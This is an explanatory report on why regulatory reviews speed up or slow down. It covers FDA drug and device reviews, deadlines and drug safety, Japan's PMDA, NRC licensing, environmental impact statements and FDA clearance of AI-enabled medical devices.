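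The timing of guidance also makes it hard to tell whether guidance shortens reviews. The FDA received its first application for a drug-eluting stent in 2002 but published guidance in 2008, after five applications and four approvals. By then its reviewers had seen most of the problems and might have judged the next stent quickly without guidance. In that case the reviewers' experience would have saved the time, and the guidance would only be a sign of that experience.

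Stern's own results partly answer this objection. Among devices after the first in each code, later ones were not reviewed noticeably faster, so there is little reason to expect the sixth stent's review to take 40% less time than the fifth's without some other change. A sudden improvement after the guidance fits the idea that the guidance helped. But Stern's finding is an average across all kinds of high-risk device, and these four groups may have been different.

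Guidance probably shortened these reviews, though perhaps by less than 6.1 months. Stern recommended publishing it sooner. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern also suggested that companies work with the FDA early in development to draw up standards before anyone applies. However, the FDA could ask for the wrong tests in early guidance, because it has not yet seen how the products fail.

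### Does guidance do the same for drugs?

Guidance probably has a smaller effect for drugs than for devices. Drugs almost always go through three phases of trials and are given in one of a few ways, such as a pill or an injection. The FDA also defines the parts of a drug application in detail. Devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, and the rules allow many kinds of trial, including some without a matched comparison group. Guidance can therefore remove more guesswork for a device company.

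Even if guidance worked as well for drugs as Stern estimates for devices, it could not explain the whole fall in review times. If no drug had useful guidance in 1980 and every drug had it in 2022, a 40% cut would have taken the median from 32.5 months to 19.5, but the actual median in 2022 was 11. Guidance probably contributed much less than this, because the FDA was already issuing guidelines for clinical trials in the 1970s and still receives drugs for which it has no specific guidance.

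The timing also fits this explanation poorly. The FDA announced standard rules for developing guidance in 1997 and formalized them in a regulation in September 2000. Most of the fall in drug review times had already happened by then, and no further large drop followed. Better applications should need fewer review cycles, but the share of drugs approved in the first cycle has shown no lasting rise since 2013.

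Generic drugs allow a more specific comparison because the FDA publishes guidance for individual products. A generic company usually has to show that its copy delivers the same amount of the active ingredient to the body, at the same rate, as the brand-name drug. The guidance describes the tests that will show this. The FDA hoped it would make applications more complete and therefore less likely to need several review cycles, according to GaBI Online's *FDA releases new guidance to speed up generics approvals*.

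*Lack of product-specific guidance slows ANDAs* (Oakes, 2020) describes an FDA study of whether companies applied to copy each of 400 brand-name drugs that became open to generic applications between 2011 and 2017. For 260 of them, the active ingredient was not new when the FDA approved the brand-name drug. Companies were almost four times as likely to apply to copy one of these 260 if guidance existed.

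That is a large difference, but the study measured whether companies applied, not how long the FDA took to review the applications. The FDA may also write guidance first for the drugs that companies most want to copy. Complex drugs, such as those that come with their own delivery device, attracted fewer applications and may be harder to write guidance for.

Oakes mentions no similar link for the other 140 drugs, which had new active ingredients when the FDA first approved them. Sales stood out instead, with companies nearly four times as likely to copy a drug with annual sales above $250 million as one with sales below $10 million. Companies applied to copy more than half of the 140 within two weeks of the earliest legal date, so they had evidently prepared long before.

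Guidance also takes work to maintain. In October 2024 the FDA revised 814 draft guidances for generic drugs to match a new international standard for testing pills and other products taken by mouth. When a revision like this comes out while a company is in the middle of a study, it creates uncertainty, at least for a while. FDA's *Product-Specific Guidances for Generic Drug Development* explains that the company can ask for a call with the agency to discuss how the new version affects its plans.

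### Standard procedures inside the FDA

The FDA has also standardized how its own staff work. Its good review practices set out when a review team should meet, when it should raise problems with the company, and who signs off on each part. A project manager keeps the team on schedule. Templates put every written review in the same order, so a supervisor can quickly find the analysis of side effects. With electronic applications, reviewers don't have to search through paper. Common data formats let them run the same software on every company's trial results without first working out what each column means.

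All of this could plausibly save time, but much of it came too late to explain the big fall in review times. The FDA published its principles for managing drug reviews in 2005, when the median review time was already about 10 months. It requires standard data formats for trials that began after December 17, 2016, and has required electronic applications in a common layout since May 2017. Less formal versions of these practices existed earlier and may have helped in the 1990s.

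Since 1997, the FDA has offered a "real-time" review for certain changes to devices already on the market, in which companies discuss the change directly with the reviewers. These reviews take about a third as long as ordinary reviews of changes, according to Endovascular Today. Some of that difference may arise because the procedure accepts only certain types of change, and simpler changes would go faster under any procedure.

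The effects of new procedures are also hard to separate from those of user fees, since the fees paid for many of the procedures. The 1997 renewal of PDUFA committed the FDA to prepare for paperless applications by 2002. The commitments tied to fees in the FDA's report to Congress for fiscal year 2023 include new guidance on trials that patients can join from home or a local clinic, new letter templates for drug safety programs, pilot programs on manufacturing, and goals for information technology. If reviews become faster after a renewal, the cause could be the guidance, the software or the additional reviewers hired with the same money.

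The same report gives some evidence that the FDA can keep its review deadlines even when it falls behind on other procedures. For fiscal year 2022, it met all 12 goals for deciding on submissions but only seven of 20 goals for meetings, replies and notices to companies. Most reviews also stayed on schedule in 2025 despite the loss of many project managers, though the teams had already planned much of that year's work.

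Staff hours per application would be a better measure of the benefits of good procedures today than review time, which may not reflect them because the FDA has little reason to finish before its deadlines. The FDA now reports changes in staff hours to Congress for each type of application, but the total would still need adjusting for how complicated the applications are.

### AI in FDA reviews

In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a large language model for its staff. Elsa does supporting tasks such as summarizing and writing reports (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). In December 2025 the agency announced that it would expand its use of AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, to support reviews before approval, inspections and office work.

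Bilodeau cites a study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, which found that the number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025. But this figure counts projects, and a project may save hundreds of hours or none. The claim that Elsa could speed up reviews describes the tool's purpose. Measuring its effect would require comparing review times for similar applications with and without it.

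The FDA's steady review times in 2025 are inconclusive because the agency introduced Elsa in the same year as the staff cuts. Elsa may have made up for some of the lost staff, but companies had submitted many of the drugs approved that year before it existed.

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary, who had pushed for AI across the agency, and its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, both left in 2026. Acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategist, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who was in charge of it. The agency has also appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. Its website has called AI "super intelligence" since a presidential order in September 2026, as the FDA's *FDA and Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.

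Summaries and first drafts are only part of a review, so AI could finish them in minutes without changing the approval date if the team is still waiting for a factory inspection or more data from the company. Reviewers also have to check the output, because a summary that leaves out a serious side effect could do harm that far outweighs the time saved.

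## Did faster reviews let through more unsafe drugs?

Faster reviews probably did little to reduce the overall safety of new drugs, though drugs approved just before a deadline may have had more safety problems later. Researchers dispute both points, partly because so few drugs prove dangerous enough to withdraw. The FDA has also come to accept weaker evidence for some drugs. That has exposed patients to drugs that didn't work, but it explains little of the fall in review times.

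### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can err by approving a drug that does more harm than good, or by delaying or refusing one whose benefits outweigh its harms. Either mistake can kill people, but the first is much easier to see. If a patient takes a new drug and their liver fails, doctors can report it, but a patient who dies while a useful drug is still under review looks like any other victim of the disease. In *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski and Wang describe a common view that this difference made the FDA too cautious, since approving a bad drug damages a regulator's reputation more than delaying a good one.

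PDUFA set review deadlines, so anyone following a drug knows when the FDA misses one, while harm from a hasty approval may take years to appear. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, argue that deadlines can therefore lead an agency to protect its record for promptness even when that leads to worse decisions.

The fees also paid for more reviewers. A larger staff might find more problems in 10 months than a smaller one found in 30, especially if an application had spent much of the 30 months waiting in a queue. So in theory, PDUFA could have made new drugs either more or less safe.

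### Withdrawals and new warnings

Estimates of the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons range from under 2% to about 4%, depending on the period. Berndt and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after PDUFA, allowing for the newer drugs' shorter time on sale. Between 2% and 3% of each group had left the market, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

This offers limited reassurance because, as *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) acknowledges, there were so few withdrawals that the comparison could easily miss a real change. If the true rate was 2.5% and each group had about 330 drugs, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 percentage points (√(2 × 0.025 × 0.975 / 330)), so the withdrawal rate could have nearly doubled without the test detecting it.

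Black-box warnings, the most serious warnings the FDA puts on a drug's label, are more common than withdrawals, so they give researchers more data. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) counted drugs that received a new black-box warning or left the market within 16 years of approval. This happened to 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after PDUFA, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. The researchers could not establish that PDUFA caused the increase, which might also reflect closer monitoring or a greater readiness to issue warnings.

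Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings before and after PDUFA. Early comparisons like this may miss many later warnings, because only half came within a drug's first 12 years on sale, according to The Hospitalist's coverage of the 2014 study.

### Review speed and side effects

Reports of side effects far outnumber withdrawals, and researchers can use them to compare individual drugs by how long the FDA took to review them. *The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) did this for 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. Doctors and patients reported 96,751 serious reactions to these drugs within two years of approval, including 17,797 deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by the US health research agency AHRQ.

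Drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious reactions and deaths, even after Olson controlled for how widely patients used each drug, how novel it was and several other factors. A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths. The average review in Olson's data became about 14 months shorter between the early and late 1990s, which by this estimate would mean about 17% more serious reactions per drug (1.12^1.4 ≈ 1.17).

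Grabowski and Wang reached a different conclusion in the same year. They studied 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002, counting adverse reaction reports from the launch year and the next two years. After controlling for novelty, sales and other factors, they found no clear relationship between review time and serious reactions. In one version of the analysis, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug per year, but the association disappeared when they used the logarithm of review time, which gives less weight to a few very slow reviews.

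The kind of drug did predict the number of reports. Priority drugs had about 57 more serious reports a year than comparable standard drugs, a large difference given that the average for all drugs was 60. Priority drugs often work in new ways and treat very sick patients, and they get the fastest reviews. A study that controls poorly for novelty can therefore make faster reviews look more dangerous than they are.

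Grabowski and Wang also found that a drug launched in the United States a year after its first launch abroad had about 20 fewer reports of serious reactions there annually than one launched in the United States first. Faster reviews may therefore have added to risk indirectly, by making Americans more often the first large group of patients to take a new drug. Grabowski and Wang's estimate for review time leaves this effect out because they controlled for the US launch delay separately.

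It is hard to say which study is right. Olson's data include more of the very slow reviews from before PDUFA, which makes an effect of speed easier to detect but harder to separate from other changes in the 1990s. Olson measured drug use with a national survey of medical spending, while Grabowski and Wang used sales to pharmacies and hospitals. Both studies relied on voluntary reports, which miss many reactions and cannot prove that the drug caused the ones they include.

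There is also a limit to what a longer review could find. Phase 3 trials usually enroll a few thousand people. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of producing even one case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Reviewing the same data for another year would not raise that chance.

### Approvals just before a deadline

A drug's total review time may not reveal a danger that comes from haste in the last few weeks of review. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested for this danger in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), using approval times for new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. From 1993 to 2004, the FDA's chance of approving a drug was 3.4 times as high in the last two months before the deadline as at other times, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*. Approvals had not clustered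 this way in the previous four decades.

Drugs approved in those two months were about three times as likely to leave the market as other drugs, and two to seven times as likely to receive a black-box warning. They had not looked especially risky beforehand. For example, they were no more likely to be the first of their type or to have gone before an advisory committee.

FDA officials disputed the study, and Carpenter returned to the question in the 2012 paper with more data. The bunching was striking. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month 6 as in month 4, and about 12 times as likely as in month 8. For 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, the researchers then compared approvals from the last two months before a deadline with all others:

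| What happened after approval | Odds ratio for approvals just before a deadline | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. For rare events such as withdrawals, the odds ratio is roughly how many times more likely the event is. The interval for withdrawals is extremely wide because so few drugs were withdrawn. Grabowski and Wang's sample, which covers much of the same period, contained only 12 withdrawn drugs.

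Carpenter and colleagues suggest that rushing does the most damage at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and may consult outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of hurrying to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee, but there was only weak evidence that this was especially true of drugs approved just before a deadline.

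The 2012 paper also estimates that each safety withdrawal is associated with 29,741 additional reports of side effects linked to a death, but it presents this estimate as only suggestive. The figure is hard to believe because Philipson and colleagues counted only 3,252 reported deaths for nine withdrawn drugs combined.

FDA staff members Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli published a rebuttal, *Time Enough for Safety*. They report that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added more controls, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA has an interest in this result, but there were so few withdrawals that correcting a handful of records could easily change the answer.

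A later study in the medical journal JAMA gives the deadline theory some support. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) examined 222 drugs approved from 2001 through 2010, of which 32% had a safety problem after approval. Drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such problems as other drugs (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of others, perhaps because the FDA can approve a drug quickly when the evidence is clear.

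None of these studies can fully separate rushed decisions from difficult ones. When the FDA approves a drug well after its deadline, it has often refused the drug once already, and the company has then supplied new data or a better label. Approvals at the deadline might therefore look worse partly because those drugs never had a second review cycle. Whether deadlines lead to rushed decisions matters more now than in the 1990s, because the median review times for priority and standard drugs are now almost exactly at their deadlines.

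Informal deadlines may cause similar problems. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examines drugs approved in a rush at the end of a month or year and estimates that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. It suggests spreading approvals more evenly, or rechecking some approvals from busy periods before making them final.

### Did the gains outweigh the harm?

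Even if faster reviews let through some dangerous drugs, patients could still have gained overall by getting good drugs sooner. Philipson and colleagues estimate that faster reviews under PDUFA were worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while withdrawn drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000. These two estimates measure quite different things, so the comparison is less decisive than it seems.

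The researchers inferred the benefit of earlier access from drug sales rather than counting the lives it saved. They estimated how much later each of 284 drugs would have arrived without PDUFA, and how much that delay would have reduced the present value of its sales. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a drug that arrives five months earlier is worth about 1.2% more (1.03^(5/12) ≈ 1.012), which matches the gain they found. They used sales to estimate companies' profits and the value to patients beyond the price paid, then divided the total by $100,000, their lower figure for the value of a year of life, to convert it into years of life.

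That total includes about $11 billion in company profits. The table lists the gains to patients separately and shows the effect of using the researchers' higher figure of $300,000 instead. The low and high estimates depend on how much of a drug's value companies capture while they hold the patent.

| Gains included | Value (billions of 1992 dollars) | Life-years at $100,000 each | Life-years at $300,000 each |
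|---|---|---|---|
| Patients only, low estimate | 7 | 70,000 | 23,000 |
| Patients only, high estimate | 19 | 190,000 | 63,000 |
| Patients and companies, low estimate | 18 | 180,000 | 60,000 |
| Patients and companies, high estimate | 31 | 310,000 | 103,000 |

The researchers measured the harm by adding up the years of life lost in the 3,252 reported deaths for the nine withdrawn drugs, assuming the patients would otherwise have had an average life expectancy. The total was 55,601 years, and three drugs accounted for 88% of it: the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), the cholesterol drug cerivastatin and the diabetes drug troglitazone. The total is about 44,000 years when discounted to 1992 in the same way as the gains.

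Philipson and colleagues call their figure an extreme upper bound because they assume that the FDA would never have approved any of the nine drugs without PDUFA, that the drugs helped nobody, and that they caused every reported death. The first assumption is especially unfavorable to PDUFA, since the FDA would probably have approved at least some of the drugs later without it.

But the figure is not a true upper bound, because it leaves out unreported deaths, about 16,000 nonfatal hospitalizations, and all harm from drugs that stayed on the market. If doctors reported fewer than about one death in four, the losses would exceed the 180,000 years at the low end of the main estimate. If a year of life is valued at $300,000, the losses already exceed the low estimate of patients' gains.

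PDUFA probably did more good than harm, because most new drugs are useful and the law cannot have caused every approval of a dangerous one. The life-years estimate adds little support for this conclusion, since reasonable changes to its assumptions can reverse the result.

### Faster reviews and weaker evidence

The FDA can also get drugs to patients sooner by asking for less evidence. This mainly shortens the trials, whereas PDUFA's deadlines shorten the review that follows. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* similarly distinguishes accelerated approval and breakthrough status, which can reduce the size and length of trials, from priority review, which speeds up the FDA's own work.

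Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure that is likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this might be whether tumors shrink rather than whether patients live longer. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. About 11% of the drugs approved from 1992 to 2022 received accelerated approval.

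The FDA has also come to rely on fewer pivotal trials, the main trials that support an approval. Darrow and colleagues found in 2020 that the share of new drugs with at least two pivotal trials fell from 81% in 1995–97 to 53% in 2015–17.

Neither change explains much of the fall in review times. Most of that fall had already happened by the late 1990s, when about four in five new drugs still had two pivotal trials. Surrogate endpoints do not seem to have made reviews much faster either. In Grabowski and Wang's data, accelerated-approval drugs submitted under PDUFA took an average of 10 months to review, the same as other priority drugs. Reviewers may have less to read when a drug has less evidence, but the decision can also be harder.

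Weaker evidence carries its own risks. In the JAMA study, drugs with accelerated approval had later safety problems at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. The surrogate endpoints may not be the cause, because the FDA knowingly accepts more risk when patients are very ill and have few other treatments.

Some of these drugs turn out not to work. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes two examples. The FDA granted accelerated approval to bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it slowed tumor growth. A later trial did not show that patients lived longer, and the agency revoked that approval in 2011. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its follow-up trial found no meaningful benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A few more months of review would not have revealed either failure,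 because the necessary trials had not finished.

Cancer drugs now account for more than 80% of accelerated approvals, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. The paper also cites earlier findings that drugs on the faster routes more often need safety warnings or other action after approval. But late side effects are a problem for cancer drugs on every route. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* explains that trials have typically followed patients for only 12 to 36 months when the FDA makes its decision, and the faster routes can shorten that further.

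Safety therefore depends heavily on what the FDA does after approval, and for years the user fees did little for that work. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in a report that the drug center had used its growth under PDUFA largely to shorten reviews and improve related processes. They warned that limited resources could delay the detection of risks from new drugs.

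## Do other approval bodies get faster with experience?

Experience alone doesn't seem to make approval bodies much faster. Japan's drug agency has sped up gradually, as one would expect from learning, but it also more than tripled its number of reviewers. The FDA takes about as long to clear a medical device containing AI as it did in 2016, although it has now authorized more than 1,600 of them. US environmental reviews got slower in the early 2010s, after federal agencies had been doing them for 40 years.

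### Japan's drug agency

Japan was once known for approving drugs late. Its Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), founded in 2004, reviews new drugs before the health minister approves them. PharmAsia News' *Japan Shortens New Drug Approval Time By 4.5 Months* reported that the average approval time had fallen to 14.7 months, citing an early annual report. *Changes in the Review Period of Drug Application and a Drug Lag* gives a median of 367 days in 2011 and 313 days in 2020. By 2024 the median was 290 days, the shortest of six major regulators.

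In *To Boost Japan-first Medical Product Approvals* (PMDA, 2020), Yasuhiro Fujiwara, chief executive of Japan's drug agency, the PMDA, says the most significant contributor to Japan's progress was better infrastructure, including an increase in review staff from 154 in 2004 to more than 560. In a later interview, *What Japan is Doing to Encourage Drug Product Submissions* (Sato and Fujiwara, 2025), he also mentions consultations that settle the design of trials before a company applies. The agency charges companies for its reviews, as the FDA does, but neither source separates the effect of the fees from that of the staff.

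Some evidence suggests that PMDA reviews got faster for reasons other than hiring. Pharma Japan reported in January 2017 that the agency had stopped adding review staff and would leave its targets for review times unchanged. The median review time fell by about 1.8% a year from 2011 to 2020 and by about 1.9% a year from 2020 to 2024, so the improvement continued after hiring stopped. Reviewers hired in the early 2010s may have taken years to become fully productive, which would be a kind of learning effect. But more consultations or a different mix of drugs could also have shortened reviews, and three medians are too few to choose between these explanations.

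Median review times can also change a lot for reasons other than a regulator's skill. In the same international comparison, the FDA was the fastest of the six regulators in 2020, with a median of 244 days. By 2024 its median had risen 46%, to 356 days, according to RAPS's *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times*. A larger share of standard drugs probably explains much of the increase.

Faster reviews also helped Japanese patients less than the median review times suggest, because companies typically apply in Japan long after they first apply elsewhere. In 2024, the typical gap between the two applications was 1,427 days, or almost four years, while the PMDA's review time was only 66 days shorter than the FDA's.

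### Generic drugs at the FDA

If experience makes reviews faster, the effect should be easy to see with generic drugs, because each one is a copy of a drug that the FDA has already approved. Congress created the modern short application for generics in 1984, so by 2012 the FDA had almost three decades of practice with it.

Yet in March 2012 the median review time was about 31 months and more than 2,500 applications were waiting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generic Drugs and GDUFA Reauthorization*. By October the backlog had reached nearly 3,000, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Approves More Generic Drugs but Competition Still Lags* (2019). The Congressional Research Service's *The Generic Drug User Fee Amendments (GDUFA)* attributes the delays to a lack of resources, since companies were submitting more applications and more foreign factories needed inspection.

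The FDA began charging user fees for generics in October 2012, 20 years after PDUFA introduced them for new drugs. In return, the agency agreed to clear its backlog of generic applications and, by fiscal year 2017, to act on straightforward applications within 10 months, according to Citeline's *GDUFA Performance Goals For Fiscal Years 2013-2017*.

The average time to a first-cycle approval for generic drugs fell by nearly 73% between fiscal years 2013 and 2017, according to Citeline's *Generic Drug Assessment Times Show Improvement In GDUFA Performance Report*. But this figure covers only applications approved at the first attempt, and for the latest years it covers only those approved by the time of the report. Citeline expected the averages to rise as the FDA approved more of the later applications.

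Total times were much worse. Generics that won full approval in the first quarter of 2018 had taken a median of 41.9 months, according to RAPS's *New FDA Generic Drug Reports*. This was partly because the backlog raised the figures, as it had for new drugs in 1992 and 1993. By fiscal year 2024 the quarterly medians were between 26 and just over 29 months, and the means between 39 and 42, according to Citeline's *US FDA Generic Drug Approvals, Other Actions Declined As Approval Times Climbed*. So after 12 years of fees the median was only a few months shorter than before the fees began, if both figures count time the same way. These times run to full approval, so for some drugs they include waiting for a patent to expire.

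The 10-month goal did little to shorten total approval time because the FDA refuses most generic applications in the first cycle. It approved only 17.6% in that cycle in fiscal year 2024, and the rate has never reached 20% since the agency began publishing it in 2018. About 40% are approved in the second cycle, so the median application needs two. If each cycle takes 10 months and the company takes six months to respond between them, approval comes after 26 months.

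The fees and deadlines fit the later improvement better than experience does, since the queue grew as reviewers gained experience in the years before 2012. The low first-cycle approval rate is harder to reconcile with learning, because more than four in five applications still fail in the first cycle, even with product-specific guidance and companies that apply repeatedly.

### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license a new US reactor before anyone can run it. Under the process it adopted in 1989, only two reactors began operating in nearly 40 years, according to *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, an analysis by the think tank American Action Forum. That low count reflects demand as much as the regulator, because companies ordered few reactors in those decades. But it means the NRC got little practice at licensing new reactors over that time.

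In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up. According to the NRC, the order allows at most 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and one year for a decision to let an existing reactor keep running. Starting May 23, 2025, the NRC cut the schedules for its safety evaluations to 12 and 18 months. A safety evaluation comes before the final decision, so the NRC could meet those schedules and still miss the order's deadlines.

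Several reviews have since finished early. The NRC compares its actual times with its planned ones:

| Review | Planned (months) | Actual (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor | 27 | 18 |
| Approval of NuScale's US460 reactor design | 24 | 22 |
| Safety review of the Columbia-class propulsion plant | 14 | 10 |

These figures are weaker evidence than a comparison with earlier reviews would be, because an agency can take less time than a generous plan allows without having become faster.

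License renewals are a better test of experience, because the NRC has done so many. It has renewed the licenses of 97 reactors and approved second renewals for 13. Power Magazine reported that the fastest second renewal so far, for the Robinson plant, took less than 12 months. The NRC finished it within a year of the president's order, which had just set a limit of one year. In an NRC press release (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh called the order "the catalyst" for the agency's recent results. Congress had also put pressure on the agency by passing a law in 2024 to modernize licensing. Either the order or the law fits the timing better than a gradual gain from practice.

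The same order, the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, may also have reduced how much the NRC checks. It cut the staff and role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, to the legal minimum and required it to concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy." Nobody will know for years whether that affects safety.

Deadlines have worked less well for the NRC's own rules. The president gave the agency until November 23, 2026 to rewrite all of them, and in March officials said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, at least two of the final rules were not due until February 2027, according to a schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

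### Environmental impact statements

An environmental impact statement is an analysis that a federal agency must publish before it carries out or permits a project that could significantly affect the environment. The project usually has to wait for the statement, although the statement isn't itself an approval. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) created the requirement, so agencies had about four decades of practice by 2010.

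The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, measured how long 1,903 of these statements took, from the agency's first public notice to the final document. Its results are in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025):

| Year the agency finished the statement | Median time (years) | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
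| 2013–2016 | 3.5 | 21% |
| 2017–2020 | 3.1 | 27% |
| 2021–2024 | 2.4 | 39% |

Reviews had become slower before that improvement. The council puts the 2024 median of 2.2 years at 20% below the 2010 median, which must therefore have been about 2.8 years (2.2 / 0.8). The median for 2013–2016 was around nine months longer than in 2010, despite forty years of experience.

In June 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to finish an environmental impact statement and one year to finish an environmental assessment, a shorter kind of review. It also limited most statements to 150 pages. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, an agency can extend a deadline, but only by as much time as it needs to finish.

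Most of the drop to 2.2 years came before the new limits, so they can't explain most of it. The median was 3.6 years in 2019 and 2.5 in 2021. It rose to 2.8 in 2022, then fell to 2.5 in 2023 and 2.2 in 2024. A typical statement finished in 2024 had begun in 2022, before the law existed. The council warns that it cannot yet tell from its data what effect the deadline has had.

The other possible explanations don't fit much better. A 2020 regulation had already set targets of two years and one year and narrowed what agencies had to study, but it took effect in the middle of the decline, and the next administration reversed parts of it. Congress also gave the council $62.5 million in 2022, on top of its usual $3.5 million to $4.7 million a year (GAO, 2025), but most of the decline had already happened, and other agencies write the statements. The mix of projects may have changed too. Full statements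 are only about 1% of environmental reviews, so moving a few simpler projects into or out of that group can change the median without anyone working faster.

### How requirements accumulate

Experience can make a review longer as well as shorter, because an agency learns about new things to check. In a very simple model,

review time = number of checks × time per check

Practice reduces the time per check. But each accident, lawsuit or unpleasant surprise can add to the number of checks. Suppose staff get 2% quicker at each check every year while the number of checks grows by 3% a year. After 20 years, each check takes a third less time, but the whole review takes 21% longer:

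0.98²⁰ × 1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.21

These rates are invented, but there are good reasons to expect the number of checks to grow. When a product causes harm, everyone can see which check was missing. It is much harder to show that a check is useless, because one that never finds a problem may be the reason companies are careful. Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Opponents of a highway can sue because its environmental impact statement left out an effect on wetlands, but they can't easily sue because it was too long, so a cautious agency writes the extra pages. Staff then use the long statement as a model for the next one.

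The NRC's chairman, Nieh, describes something like this in nuclear licensing. In a press release announcing one of the new rules, Nieh said that the existing regulations had not kept pace with technology and that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks." Removing old requirements is itself slow, which may be why they build up. The NRC planned to publish 21 proposed rules by July 2026 to carry out the president's order.

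rebuilding.tech's *Redesigning NEPA Regulation to Unleash American Energy* argues that regulations expanded the environmental review law far beyond its original purpose over several decades, exposing projects to years of delay and lawsuits. The paper is advocacy for cutting the rules, and Nieh works under an order to cut them, so neither source is neutral. The Council on Environmental Quality did not try to identify why some reviews take so long. Its report mentions changes to projects, funding, community concerns and pauses by the applicant, all of which could occur even if the rules had not grown.

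Accumulated requirements are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the slowdown of the early 2010s. Some requirements are worth the delay. For example, few people would now want to drop the 1962 requirement to prove that drugs work.

### Medical devices that contain AI

The FDA had authorized 1,614 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026). The total includes some products more than once, because a new version can need its own authorization. Annual authorizations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. About three-quarters of the total are in radiology, where the software might flag a possible stroke on a scan so a doctor looks at it sooner.

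About 96% of these devices went through 510(k) clearance, which relies on precedent because the maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through De Novo classification instead, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

With so many similar products arriving so quickly, any learning effect should be easy to see. Joshi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices*, calculated the time from application to decision for devices on the FDA's October 2023 list:

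| Year of decision | AI devices authorized | Median time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 18 | 154 |
| 2017 | 26 | 119 |
| 2018 | 63 | 115.5 |
| 2019 | 77 | 128 |
| 2020 | 107 | 145 |
| 2021 | 123 | 120 |
| 2022 | 139 | 133 |
| 2023 (part of the year) | 108 | 148 |

FDA review times for machine learning-enabled devices have been roughly flat since 2016 and, if anything, have risen since 2018. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a median of 162 days for 168 devices authorized in 2024. For 510(k) clearances alone, the median was 151 days in 2024 and 142 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from *2025 Year in Review*, a survey by the consultancy Innolitics. These counts use slightly different lists of devices, so the small differences between them mean little.

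The first device of a kind takes longer to review. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, found a median of 264 days for De Novo devices and 134 for 510(k) clearances. The two routes also require different evidence, so the lack of a precedent can't explain the whole difference. Alshahrani counted 40 De Novo grants, 22 of which created categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices. This resembles Stern's finding that reviewing the first high-risk device in a category settled most of the questions for later ones.

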